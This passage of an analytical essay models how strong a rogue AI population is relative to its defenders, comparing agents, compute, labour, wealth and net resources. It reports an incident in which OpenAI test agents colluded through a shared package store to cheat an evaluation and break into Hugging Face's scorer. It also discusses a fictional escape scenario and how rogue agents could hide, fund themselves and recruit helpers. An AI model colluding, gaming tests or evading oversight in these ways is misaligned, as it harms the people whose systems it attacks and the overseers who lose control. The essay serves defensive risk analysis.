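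For example, an attacker can walk around a wall that covers half a border, so a complete wall is much more than twice as useful. France's Maginot Line did not extend along the Belgian frontier, partly because of the cost, and Germany took advantage of the gap when it invaded in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the defence would have done better if both France and Germany had spent twice as much.

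Their model of an invasion works the same way. Suppose an attacker can cross a border at ten places, at most one division fits at each, and an attacker that breaks through loses twice as many troops as the defender has there. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its army evenly. If each side has one division, the attacker sends all of it to one place, where it meets a tenth of a division, and 0.8 of a division gets through. If each side has three divisions, the attacker sends one to each of three places, and a total of 1.2 get through. If each side has five, the defender has half a division at every place and no attackers get through.

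The same model gives a threshold for a small attacker. If the defenders spread their total strength D evenly across N places, and the attacker needs B times the local defenders' strength to win, it breaks through when its own strength R is greater than B × D/N, provided that its whole force fits at one place. With B = 2, it needs 20% of the defenders' total strength if there are ten places, but only 0.2% if there are 1,000. This works only if the attacker keeps its target secret, as the Allies did before the Normandy landings in 1944 by tricking the German army into spreading its forces among several possible landing sites.

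In Garfinkel and Dafoe's second model, which is closer to what rogue agents might do, both sides search a program for security flaws. The defenders fix any flaw they find before the attacker or at the same time, so the attacker can use only the flaws that the defenders miss. If the program has N flaws, and the attacker finds A of them at random while the defenders find D, the attacker can expect A × (N − D)/N usable flaws. The table applies this formula to a program with 1,000 flaws.

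| Flaws the defenders find | Usable flaws for a population with 1% of total search effort | Share of effort it needs to expect one usable flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 9.2% |
| 100 | 0.9 | 1.1% |
| 500 | 2.5 | 0.4% |
| 900 | 0.9 | 1.1% |
| 990 | 0.1 | 9.2% |

At first, more searching by both sides helps the rogue population, because each side mostly finds different flaws. This stops once the defenders have found nearly all the flaws. The threshold is relative at every stage, but the share changes with the level of investment, so a government that measured it at one level could be wrong by a factor of 20 at another.

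Two of the model's assumptions could easily fail. It assumes that the two sides find flaws independently, but if both use similar AI models, they will probably find many of the same ones, which favours the defenders. It also assumes that nobody adds new flaws. If programmers, human or AI, introduce flaws faster than defenders can find them, the defenders never reach the bottom of the table.

Growth on both sides doesn't always end up favouring defence. Suppose a ship fires three interceptors at each incoming missile and each interceptor has a 50% chance of hitting. On average, one missile in eight gets through, so eight missiles produce one hit and 800 produce 100, even though the ratio of interceptors to missiles is the same. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship could ever fire enough interceptors to block every path, because the interceptors would get in each other's way. Defensive drones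 might manage it, since they can hover and coordinate, but this is far from certain.

The outcome depends most on whether the defenders can eventually cover every route of attack. This matters more as AI progresses, because AI lets both sides find more flaws or control more drones for the same money, which has the same effect as both sides investing more. Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens for future work.

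### Applying the models to a rogue population

All of these formulas describe a single contest, but a rogue population might fight for years. Garfinkel and Dafoe guess that several rounds would not usually change their results, though they had not studied this in depth. Repetition matters less if defeat is final. Jia and colleagues describe contest functions that allow a draw. Suppose that each year the population has a 0.1% chance of winning outright and a 9.9% chance of being eliminated by the defenders, and that the year otherwise ends in a draw. If these chances never change, draws only delay the result, and the population's chance of eventually winning is 0.1/(0.1 + 9.9), or 1%.

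The population is more likely to win eventually if it can survive its defeats. If only one defeat in ten eliminates it, its eventual chance of winning rises to about 9%. If the defenders can also survive nine defeats in ten, that chance falls back to 1%. The danger therefore comes from the population being able to survive a defeat when the defenders can't, which is the same asymmetry as with weapons that need only one success.

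Hiding helps a population survive because, under Lanchester's linear law, defenders find fewer agents as fewer remain. If they remove 10% of the remaining agents each week, reducing a million agents to one takes about two and a half years. The population can attack known targets while the defenders are still searching, because banks and power companies can't hide. It therefore has both the advantage of aimed attacks under the square law and the advantage of being hard to find under the linear law.

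If the defenders compete separately rather than as one, the population's chance of winning is its R^m divided by the sum of R^m for all competitors, including itself. Suppose the population and each of 99 defenders have one unit of resources. The population's chance is then 1%, whatever the value of m. Against a united opponent with 99 units, its chance would be about 0.01% at m = 2 and 9% at m = 0.5. Division among the defenders therefore makes the population about a hundred times more likely to win when superior resources count heavily, as at m = 2. It makes the population less likely to win when they count for little, as at m = 0.5, because many small independent efforts then achieve more than one big effort with the same total resources.

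Real defenders fall somewhere between united and separate. When one company shares a security patch, it improves every other company's chances, which violates Skaperdas's assumption about third parties. Defenders may also leave the work to each other. Jia and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which people put less effort into a contest as members of a group than when competing alone. The problem may be milder when people are defending something they produce themselves. Hausken's *Production and conflict models versus rent-seeking models* finds that collective action is harder when groups fight over a prize of fixed size.

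Contest functions fit worst when a population does harm without winning. They give the chance of victory, but the missiles in the earlier example can kill sailors even if the ship's side wins the war. With three interceptors per missile, the number of hits depends on how many missiles the attacker fires, so at that ratio a threshold of ten hits, for example, corresponds to a fixed number of missiles. Similarly, if a population of rogue agents running frauds grows tenfold, and so does the economy, its share of resources stays the same, but it may rob ten times as many people. A share of resources is therefore a better guide to the danger of a takeover than to the damage a population can do without one.

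### What battles reveal about k and m

Nobody can yet estimate k or m from a conflict with a rogue AI population, because no such conflict is publicly known. The available estimates come mostly from wars. Hwang used data from 315 battles in seventeenth-century Europe and from the Second World War to estimate m and compare the ratio and difference forms. *Technologies of Conflict* (Jia and Skaperdas, 2011) reports that the ratio form fitted the seventeenth-century battles. The Second World War data can't test the difference form, because they record only the ratio of the two sides' combat power.

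Jia and Skaperdas also report estimates from a database of battles since 1600. At the average ratio of about 2.2 attackers per defender, one more attacker per defender raised the attackers' chance of winning by about five percentage points. Better leadership raised it by 45 points, better morale by 27, better intelligence by 26 and surprise by 14. Better technology had no clear effect. The historians who rated leadership and morale knew who had won, so hindsight may have exaggerated these figures. Other researchers, however, found no sign of severe bias.

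If attackers won about half of the battles at the average ratio, a gain of five points implies that m is roughly 0.45. A population with a 1% share would then have an 11% chance of winning. This figure is not very reliable, because commanders choose when to attack, and one who attacks with few troops probably has some other advantage. The Dupuy Institute also reports that in two sets of battles, the ratio of forces was a poor predictor of who won.

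There is also some evidence about k. Hwang describes a study of 81 engagements in 1943 and 1944 in which German forces consistently fought more effectively than the Allies. Effectiveness can evidently differ between armies with broadly similar weapons, but we can infer little from this about how a rogue agent would compare with a defender's agent running a better model.

Even good data from fairly equal contests might not be enough to determine the threshold for a small population. Suppose the two sides have 100 units between them, and the weaker side wins 40% of the time when it has 40 units. The ratio form with m = 1 fits this, and so does a difference form with h = 0.02. When the weaker side has 20 units, the two formulas still give similar chances of winning, 20% and 23%. When it has one unit, they give 1% and 12%. Under the ratio form, a population needs 10% of the resources to have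 a 10% chance of winning, but under the difference form even the smallest population has a higher chance than that.

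## Units for comparing a rogue population with its defenders

The formulas for conflict all compare R with D, so both sides' resources must be in the same unit. Analysts could count agents, chips, money or people, and the same population can look enormous by one count and tiny by another. A good unit should be measurable, more of it should bring more power to act, and it should be worth about the same to a rogue population as to its defenders. No candidate does well on all three criteria.

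### Counting agents

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the best real case for trying out a count of agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs it for METR from records at OpenAI. On 8 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym, intending each to work alone. Some tasks were accidentally impossible, and the agents given them looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave messages for each other in a shared store of software packages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used this message board, sending over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. The attackers' main aim was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

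The figure of 700 attackers is a total for several days. According to SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*, agents left the board when they used up their token budgets or finished their runs, so fewer were active at any one moment. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, no more than 6% of them used the board and no more than 3.5% joined the attack.

The agents also didn't contribute equally. While it was active, one agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. In a shorter post under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) describes how another agent designed an upload that tricked Hugging Face's server into sharing unrelated files. Within hours, hundreds of agents were using it. Without that discovery, the other 699 agents might have achieved much less.

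Having many agents did help, however. Some agents ended their own runs so that the rest could see how the scorer reacted, and Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group reached milestones no agent could have reached alone. A headcount doesn't show whether agents share their results, and a thousand agents that do can be far more powerful than a thousand that don't.

The biggest problem with counting the attacking force as 700 agents is that they had no resources of their own. OpenAI supplied all their computing power, and they couldn't have kept any chips against its wishes. OpenAI rents nearly all its hardware, so a cloud company probably owned the chips, but OpenAI decided what ran on them. A large fraction of two batches of agents stopped early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators don't know, and activity on the board fell sharply by the end of the next day.

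Counting agents is also difficult. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, but they still had to reconstruct when messages were sent and leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. They spent roughly $400,000 on model usage. Anyone tracking a rogue population on strangers' servers would have far less evidence.

*Rogue Replication Timeline*, a fictional scenario that branches off from AI 2027 in mid-2026, is one of the few forecasts that give the size of a rogue population as a number of agents. In the story, a developer releases the weights of a sufficiently capable model, and people set copies loose to make money or cause trouble. The number of rogue agents reaches about 100,000 by November 2026 and about a million by early 2027.

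November 2026 has passed, and nobody has publicly reported a full escape. It is far more likely that the forecast was much too high than that the population is extremely well hidden, because a fifth of the imagined agents, or 20,000, were engaged in cyberwarfare, and that many would be hard to overlook.

Even if the forecast had been right, the number of agents alone would be a poor measure of the danger. In the scenario, 70% of the agents aim only to earn money, 7% have miscellaneous goals, and 3%, or about 3,000, aim to destroy things. Early in 2027, thieves copy a much stronger model, which quickly replaces the one most of the rogue agents had been running. That change would hardly affect the number of agents. 100,000 agents is also not many by the defenders' standards, since OpenAI started tens of thousands for one test.

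### Compute

Chips are easier to count than agents because a handful of companies design nearly all of them. They don't consistently disclose exact sales, but analysts can estimate them from earnings reports and press coverage. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Google's holdings at about five million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total. Epoch AI estimates that Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China.

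These figures describe who owns chips, not who uses them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts a rented chip under the cloud company that owns it, so OpenAI and Anthropic hardly appear. The difference matters for a rogue population because an owner can cut off a renter's access. A population that rents 20,000 chips can use them only until the owner works out who the customer is.

The most recent estimate of the world's total, about 20 million H100-equivalents, is for the end of 2025. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, finds that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If the stock tripled in 2025, that year added about 13 million. Adding 2.5 times as much in 2026 would contribute another 33 million and bring the total to roughly 53 million, a little less than another tripling would give. This is only an extrapolation,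 and even the published estimates are uncertain, since most of Epoch AI's ranges for chip sales span a factor of about two. The estimates also cover only dedicated AI chips, so they would exclude a population running on television boxes.

Suppose a rogue population has 20,000 H100-equivalents. The table converts this into other units.

| Measure | 20,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Share of world AI compute, end of 2025 | 0.1% |
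| Share of world AI compute, end of 2026 (extrapolated) | About 0.04% |
| Share of the largest known data centre | About 3% |
| Cost to rent for a year | About $350 million |
| Cost to build | About $1 billion |
| Electricity | 22 to 31 megawatts |
| Agents running at once | 40,000 to 800,000 |

The largest known data centre, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 700,000 H100-equivalents, cost $35 billion and uses about 1.1 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI. At the same price per H100-equivalent, 20,000 would cost $1 billion. They would use about as much electricity as 20,000 American homes, which would be hard to hide at one site but not if the agents spread themselves across many cloud accounts.

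OpenAI's spending gives a rough idea of what it costs to rent compute. It planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times its 2025 budget, which implies it spent about $17 billion in 2025. Over that year its capacity grew from about 386,000 H100-equivalents to 1.74 million. Dividing the spending by the average capacity gives about $2 per hour for each H100-equivalent. At that rate, renting 20,000 of them for a year (8,760 hours) would cost about $350 million.

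A rogue population would probably pay more for compute than OpenAI, which buys in bulk on long contracts. A customer with a false identity has to accept whatever terms it can find. Rents may also rise, since demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the world's capacity to produce them, according to Sevilla (2026) in *Is a compute crunch coming?*

The number of agents is the least certain figure in the table. It equals the number of chips, times the tokens each chip produces per second, divided by the tokens each agent needs per second. Suppose each agent needs 50 tokens per second. The calculation about hijacked household devices was based on the assumption that an H100 running a small model produces about 2,000 tokens per second, which is enough for 40 agents per chip, or 800,000 in all. The same hardware would run 200,000 agents with an intermediate model at 500 tokens per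 second per chip, and 40,000 with a very large model at 100. The population could therefore run 20 times as many agents by switching from the very large model to the small, less capable one.

Some harmful acts need hardly any compute. At two agents per chip, the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face would have needed 350 H100-equivalents, or 0.02% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Renting that many for five days would cost about $84,000, much less than the investigators spent on model usage to find out what had happened. A company that compared its chips with the attackers' would have learned almost nothing about its risk of a break-in.

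An H100-equivalent also isn't equally useful to both sides. The unit counts arithmetic operations, but Li (2026) argues in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* for also comparing chips by their memory and the links between them. AI 2027 used memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its own memory, to estimate how many research agents a company could run. Newer chips run more agents per H100-equivalent than older ones, so a rogue population with only old chips is weaker than its total suggests. It would be weaker still if its chips were spread across thousands of places, because the largest models need many chips with fast connections between them.

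### Adjusting for the quality of the models

A chip does more useful work when it runs a better model. Most rogue populations would probably run open-weight models. In June 2026, Bogaart and colleagues reported that since January these models had trailed the best closed models by about four months.

To turn a delay into a number of chips, one can use the rate at which a given level of performance gets cheaper. If the cost falls by a factor of g each year and the population's model is t years behind, then

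effective compute = actual compute ÷ g^t

Epoch AI finds that g has ranged from 9 to 900, depending on the level of performance. With a four-month lag, a rogue population's 20,000 H100-equivalents are therefore worth about 9,600 of the defenders' if g is 9, and about 2,100 if g is 900. With a one-year lag, they are worth about 2,200 and 22, respectively.

This method probably overstates the penalty, because some of the fall in cost comes from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins, neither of which makes the defenders' models better. It also works only for tasks that the older model can do. If only the newer model can find a certain kind of security flaw, running the older one on more chips will not find it.

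Percentage differences in test scores are not a sound basis for the adjustment when the scale has no natural zero. An analyst could add 1,000 to every score on Epoch AI's capability index without changing what it measures. So although Claude Fable 5.2's record score on the index is about 3% above that of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a chip running Fable doesn't necessarily do 3% more work. Bogaart and colleagues describe a new version of the method that gives the probability that one model is more capable than another, for instance 72% for Astra over Claude Opus 5.5. That helps to decide which side has the better model, but not how many chips the advantage is worth.

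The gap can also favour the rogue agents. OpenAI had kept the main model in the Hugging Face attack for internal use, and Greenblatt estimates that a released model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. Hugging Face therefore had to defend itself against a model that it couldn't have bought. OpenAI had that model too, so the size of the quality adjustment depends on the defender. For a population that escaped from a laboratory with an unreleased model, t would be zero against that laboratory and negative against everyone else.

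### Human-equivalent labour

Human-equivalent labour combines the number of agents, their speed and their skill:

labour = copies × speed × quality

Suppose the population runs 200,000 copies. If each works at a person's pace but for 168 hours a week instead of 40, its speed is 4.2. If each does a fifth as much useful work per hour as a skilled person, its quality is 0.2. The population then does the work of 168,000 people.

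Denain and colleagues get a similar answer for OpenAI in 2025. They calculated that the company had about seven million digital workers, while its compute grew from 0.39 to 1.74 million H100-equivalents during the year. That is 4 to 18 workers per H100-equivalent, so a population with 20,000 H100-equivalents would have 80,000 to 360,000 workers.

This unit has an advantage over chips and agents because it can include people. Defenders include police officers, engineers and doctors as well as AI, so counting only machines leaves most of them out. The unit's weakness is that it represents quality with a single number.

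Suppose a project has 100 steps and fails if any step goes wrong. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes the project in 37% of attempts. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes it about once in 38,000 attempts. The second agent is about nine-tenths as reliable as the first on a single step, but it would take about 14,000 agents like it to match the first on the whole project.

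Those 14,000 are useful only if they can recognise success. Hacking suits them because a break-in either works or doesn't, so agents can discard the failures. If they are designing a drug or planning a political campaign, they may have one good plan among 38,000 and no way to tell which it is.

Voting doesn't always make a group more accurate. If 101 agents answer a yes-or-no question independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. At 40% individual accuracy, the majority is right only about 2% of the time, and adding more agents makes the group worse. Copies of one model share many of their mistakes, so voting helps them less even when each copy is usually right.

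If weak agents have no chance of succeeding at a task, no number of them can match one expert at it. In OpenAI's test, agents with impossible tasks were no more able to solve them honestly when they worked together. Working together did help them look for ways to cheat, because cheating was a different task that they had some chance of completing.

Human-equivalent labour is a reasonable unit for work that many people can do separately, such as running frauds, writing messages to victims or sorting stolen files, but a poor one for work that depends on the single best mind. Even when workers are equally capable, each additional worker usually contributes less than the last, as happens in research.

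### Wealth

Money buys chips, people and materials, so it seems a natural common unit. The illustrative population needs $350 million a year for rent. That is less than 0.0004% of the world's annual output of well over $100 trillion, about 0.01% of the roughly $2.7 trillion that governments spent on their armed forces in 2024, and about 0.2% of the roughly $200 billion that organisations spend on cybersecurity each year.

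The population looks much bigger when compared with criminals. American prosecutors say that the LockBit ransomware group and its partners collected at least $500 million in ransoms over about four years. The population would need almost three times the group's average yearly income just to rent its chips. In February 2025, however, North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, and an exceptional theft like that would cover the rent for more than four years.

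*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You, gives figures for one defender, Anthropic. The company spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A rogue population with $350 million a year could almost have matched Anthropic's 2023 budget, but in the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic was spending that much in a little over three days.

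Analysts should compare a rogue population's income with its defenders' income, and its savings with their savings. Comparisons of wealth often mix the two. A population with $1.5 billion saved and no income can survive a crackdown on fraud, but it will eventually run out of money. A population that earns $350 million a year and saves nothing can last indefinitely, unless banks freeze its accounts for a month and it can't pay for its servers. The thefts from Bybit and others show that a population with no savings can acquire large savings in a day.

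A dollar is worth less to a rogue population than to a company. If money launderers take 15% and banks freeze a tenth of what remains, each stolen dollar buys about 77 cents' worth of goods. The population also can't sue a supplier who cheats it or raise money by selling shares. But it pays no taxes and spends nothing on legal compliance.

Measuring a rogue population's wealth would be difficult but possible. Many cryptocurrencies record every payment on a public ledger, so investigators can often follow the money. But they might know an account's balance without knowing whether it belonged to a rogue population or an ordinary gang.

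### People who help

Agents need people for physical work, and some people have access that agents can't easily get. People might help for pay, because the agents have deceived them, or because they sympathise with the agents. *Rogue Replication Timeline* adds coercion as another reason. There is hardly any evidence yet about how many people a rogue population could recruit.

Skilled people are cheap compared with chips. A hundred of them at $150,000 a year would cost $15 million, about 4% of the population's rent. However, if each helper who knows the truth has a 2% chance of going to the police in a given year, the chance that nobody does is 82% with ten helpers and 13% with a hundred. Deceived helpers are safer because they have less to report, but they can't use their own judgement to help a plan they don't know about.

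Human helpers matter mostly for what they can access. In the scenario, a few million activists campaign for AI rights, and a fifth of the public sympathises. Meanwhile, someone at a cloud company notices that a customer is running a secret frontier model, copies the weights and sells them. That person adds more to the rogue population's abilities than the whole movement does. The scenario is fictional, but real organisations do have insiders with this kind of access, and in a headcount one such insider would count for less than any two sympathisers.

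One reader of the scenario objected that it underestimated how hard the agents would work to recruit human supporters. If the reader is right, counting only agents and chips would understate the population's power. A large following might be of little use in a hacking campaign but very useful in an election, or when a government decides whether to shut down data centres.

The defenders' people can work openly. A police officer can search a building, and a bank employee can close an account, with everyone's approval. A rogue population's human helpers often have to do similar work in secret, which makes each of them less productive.

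### What is left after upkeep

Students of international politics have had to combine unlike resources for much longer. The Composite Index of National Capability, which many of them use to compare countries, averages a country's shares of the world total in six categories: population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military personnel and military spending. If s₁ to s₆ are those shares, the index is

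(s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅ + s₆) ÷ 6

One could build a similar index for rogue populations by averaging their shares of the world's agents, chips and income, but a bad unit would still distort the average. Suppose the illustrative population has 0.1% of the world's agents, 0.1% of its chips and 0.0003% of its income, which gives a score of about 0.07%. If it then switches to a smaller model that runs four times as many agents per chip, its score rises to about 0.17%, although its agents have become less capable.

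A deeper problem with the national index is that it counts costs as strengths. A country can raise its score by enlarging its army and burning more oil, even if it can't afford either. Beckley (2018) objects in *The power of nations* that most measures of power add up a country's wealth and military assets without deducting what it pays to police, protect and serve its own people, so they exaggerate the power of poor countries with large populations. In his view, power depends on net resources, which The Strategy Bridge's *The Topography of Geopolitics* describes as what a nation has available to use after covering its internal costs.

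ISSF's *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled*, a discussion of a book by Beckley, describes how he draws up a balance sheet of assets and liabilities for each country. This is the ideal method, but few countries have good enough accounts going back far enough, so he also uses a simple approximation, GDP multiplied by GDP per person.

For example, a country with a billion people who each produce $5,000 has a GDP of $5 trillion, while one with 50 million people who each produce $60,000 has a GDP of $3 trillion. The first country is stronger by GDP, but the second is about seven times as strong by Beckley's formula, because the first spends most of its output on keeping a billion people alive. China, for instance, lost the First Opium War to Britain despite having a much larger economy when the war began in 1839.

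Beckley finds that net measures predict the outcomes of wars and disputes between great powers over the past 200 years better than gross ones. Other researchers have been cautious about relying on his formula, GDP times GDP per person, alone. The Lowy Institute's *Economic capability 2035* (2026) includes a forecast of it in the institute's power index, but gives it less than 1% of the total weight. Any index can also go out of date. Tellis (2000), in *Measuring national power in the postindustrial age*, addressed the suspicion that industrial measures like those in older indices no longer captured what made a country powerful.

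A rogue population must also pay for its upkeep, which covers both chips and concealment, including false identities, money laundering and the compute its agents use to watch for pursuers. The table compares two imaginary populations that rent their chips at $2 an hour.

| | Larger population | Smaller population |
|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 20,000 | 5,000 |
| Yearly income | $400 million | $150 million |
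| Rent | $350 million | $88 million |
| Concealment | $30 million | $12 million |
| Left to spend on its goals | $20 million | $50 million |

The smaller population has a quarter of the chips but two and a half times as much money left to spend after upkeep. The closest equivalent to Beckley's measure, GDP times GDP per person, is income times income per chip, which wrongly rates the larger population almost twice as highly. Beckley needed an approximation because the accounts of many countries are missing. But a rogue population's largest expense is rent, which can be estimated from its chips, so it makes more sense to subtract the upkeep directly.

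The same subtraction applies to the agents' time. With 200,000 agents, an annual rent of $350 million is about 20 cents per agent per hour, so an agent that can earn a dollar an hour needs to spend only a fifth of its time covering its rent. Legal work probably wouldn't pay that well for long. Any legal business can run the same open-weight model on the same rented chips without having to hide, and competition between such businesses pushes the price of the work down towards the cost of the chips. A rogue population that sold ordinary services could then cover its rent at best. To have much left over, it would need crime, savings, gifts from supporters, or a skill that its competitors lack.

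A rogue population could avoid rent by hijacking chips, but its main constraint would then be staying hidden. If the agents can use only 5% of each machine's capacity without its owner noticing, 20,000 hijacked H100-equivalents give them the capacity of 1,000. A population that paid for chips with stolen cards would be somewhere between renting and hijacking, with full use of each chip until the card's owner complained.

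### Matching the unit to the harm

For a persistent nuisance, the best units are absolute amounts of damage, such as money stolen or machines hijacked per year, because a victim's loss doesn't shrink when the world has more chips. These amounts are also the easiest to measure, since victims report them, although investigators may not know which losses rogue agents caused.

For break-ins, the useful comparison is between the labour that rogue AIs and defenders each put into the same software, adjusted for the quality of their models. The world's total compute hardly matters if nobody uses it to check that software.

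The danger of a mass-casualty attack depends first on the models' ability and then on how many serious attempts the population can pay for. Suppose an attempt needs a five-person team and a laboratory and costs $2 million. The larger population in the table can afford ten attempts a year and the smaller one 25. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, their yearly chances are about 1% and 2.5%. Money left after upkeep therefore ranks the two populations correctly, whereas counting chips or agents would rank the larger one as more dangerous. Access to even one trained biologist might matter more than money, chips or agents.

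For a race in AI research, compute is probably the best single unit, because both sides need it to run AI researchers and their experiments. The comparison should count only compute that the population can use together, since 20,000 chips in separate homes can't train a large model.

A bid for lasting control over the world involves all of these activities at once, so it needs a broad unit. Human-equivalent labour after upkeep seems the least bad choice, with a separate check on whether either side can do important things that the other can't do at all. If nine-tenths of the illustrative population's 168,000 workers are busy earning rent and hiding, about 17,000 are left to pursue its goals. That is 0.24% of the seven million that OpenAI alone could have deployed in 2025. But the seven million includes labour needed for upkeep, and many of those workers would have been busy serving OpenAI's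 customers.

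## How much of the defenders' advantage can be used

The defenders use most of their resources for things other than defence. Their data centres serve paying customers, their engineers build products, and their police deal with ordinary crime. Strength in a conflict depends on committed resources, meaning those each side puts into the fight, so a rogue population's share of the world's resources is a poor guide to its strength.

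### Total and committed resources

Suppose a rogue population has 0.1% of the world's compute and commits all of it to a conflict. If the defenders commit only 0.1% of the remaining 99.9%, the two sides are evenly matched. At the end of 2025, each side would have committed about 20,000 H100-equivalents, and the defenders' other 19.96 million would have made no difference.

If the defenders commit a fraction u of their resources, the population's share of committed resources is R/(R + uD). To keep that share below s*, they need

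u > (R/D) × (1 − s*)/s*

The table shows what this means if s* is 10%.

| Population's share of world compute | Part of their own compute that defenders must commit |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 5% | 47% |
| 10% | 100% |

Defenders have to make some effort to keep a small population's share low, though not much. Organisations spend less than 0.2% of world output on cybersecurity each year, and that spending has to cover every other kind of intruder too.

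A rogue population can't commit all its compute either. If it uses nine-tenths of its compute to earn money for rent and to hide, the defenders need to commit only a tenth of the amount in the table.

### What delays mobilisation

Before defenders commit more resources, somebody has to notice the population, and the people in charge have to agree that it is a threat, have legal authority to act, and accept the sacrifices involved.

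The AI-assisted attacks of autumn 2026 were fairly easy to detect. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that, according to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, human attackers were using AI agents that searched their targets exhaustively, which was noisy. The agency warned that future tools might be stealthier. A rogue population that must hide to survive has more reason to be quiet than a criminal who wants one quick theft.

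Defenders also need to avoid false alarms. Suppose 100 of a cloud company's 100,000 customers are rogue agents, and a test catches 99% of them but also flags 1% of the innocent customers. The test then flags 1,098 accounts, 999 of them innocent. If the company closes them all, it loses about ten innocent customers for every rogue agent it removes.

Even people on the same side can take years to agree. PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) recounts how a developer found the first signs of a serious flaw in 2024. The security team proposed several fixes, but each had drawbacks, such as breaking existing software. The team made decisions by consensus, feared choosing wrongly and knew of no working attack, so the work repeatedly stalled. The foundation calls the delay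 a structural failure and also blames a shortage of staff.

A researcher at the security firm Calif ended the delay on 11 August 2026 by reporting a working attack. All of the foundation's security staff made the flaw their top priority, eventually working through weekends and around the clock, and released a fix 71 days later. Defenders can evidently mobilise fast once somebody shows them the danger. But a rogue population might not give them a harmless demonstration first, and governments would have more to disagree about than a few programmers did. People may not agree even afterwards. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted.

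Legal authority tends to be narrow. In early 2021 hackers broke into many thousands of servers running Microsoft's Exchange email software and left behind tools that let them return. That April, a court allowed the FBI to delete those tools from hundreds of American computers without asking the owners first. The FBI did not repair the flaw that let the hackers in, or look for other malware. Removing an AI population from hijacked machines in fifty countries would require many such permissions, and some governments might refuse.

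Finally, defensive measures cause losses of their own. On the day of the PHP fix, government agencies and media organisations were among those responding, and operators around the world took their own websites offline as a precaution, according to *PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026). Each operator bears the full loss from its own shutdown, while some of the benefit goes to others whom the attackers would have reached through its servers.

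The delays matter most when the population is growing. Suppose it has 0.1% of the world's compute and doubles its share every three months. If the defenders take six months to respond, its share reaches 0.4%. The defenders must then commit 3.6% of their compute, instead of 0.9%, to keep the population's share of the compute committed by both sides at 10%.

### Access and performance

Defenders might make up for a small commitment with better AI. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) examines whether defenders can stay ahead as AI gets cheaper. Training a model to a given level of performance costs less every year because chips improve and better algorithms need less computation. Training a model to 93% accuracy on a standard image-recognition test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

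As this cost falls, more people can afford a model with a given level of ability (the access effect), and everyone, including the biggest spenders, gets a better model for the same money (the performance effect).

A simple formula shows how the two effects fit together. Suppose ability depends on spending multiplied by efficiency, and efficiency grows by a factor of g each year. If everyone's spending stays constant, someone with 1/n of the leader's budget reaches each level of ability

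log n ÷ log g

years after the leader. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that AI chips' performance per dollar doubled about every two years, and that image-recognition algorithms needed half as much computation every nine months. Together these make g about 3.6. A developer with a thousandth of the leader's budget would then be about 5.4 years behind, and would stay that far behind indefinitely.

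The access effect supports absolute thresholds. If c* is the ability to help make a biological weapon, more groups gain it as costs fall, and they keep it however far the leader advances. The performance effect supports relative thresholds, because by the time the small developer reaches c*, the leader has had 5.4 years to build defences with it and also has more advanced capabilities.

Whether the defenders' advantage is useful depends on the task. In what Pilz and colleagues call zero-sum competition, such as algorithmic trading, even a slightly better model can win most of the rewards. Other tasks have a performance ceiling, beyond which a better model no longer helps. Guessing a television box's default password probably has one. Once a rogue population's models reach the ceiling, the defenders lose their advantage in quality, though they can still run more copies.

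For some tasks, a better model may not be enough. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein-prediction model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker model. Developers may also fail to notice that their model has a dangerous ability until many people can use it, which would waste their head start.

### How far behind open-weight models are

The 5.4-year calculation assumes that people use only models they train themselves. Anyone who can download a model that a company spent heavily to train gets the access effect much sooner. Bogaart and colleagues estimated in June 2026 that this lag was about four months, though it may be longer or shorter for a particular skill such as hacking.

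If open-weight models lag closed ones by only a few months, defenders have little time to build a defence. Suppose a new closed model finds a flaw on the day of its release, and an open-weight model can find the same flaw four months later. If programmers need 71 days to fix it, as they did with PHP, everyone has about seven weeks to install the fix. With a lag of three months, they would have less than three weeks.

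Some attackers don't have to wait for an open-weight model. The NCSC reported that they were also buying access to commercial models from illegal resellers. A rogue population could do the same, although the company that runs the model could cut it off. Laboratories, meanwhile, have unreleased models that may be further ahead than this estimate suggests, but these protect a hospital or a bank only if the laboratory uses them on its behalf.

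### Finding a flaw, fixing it and installing the fix

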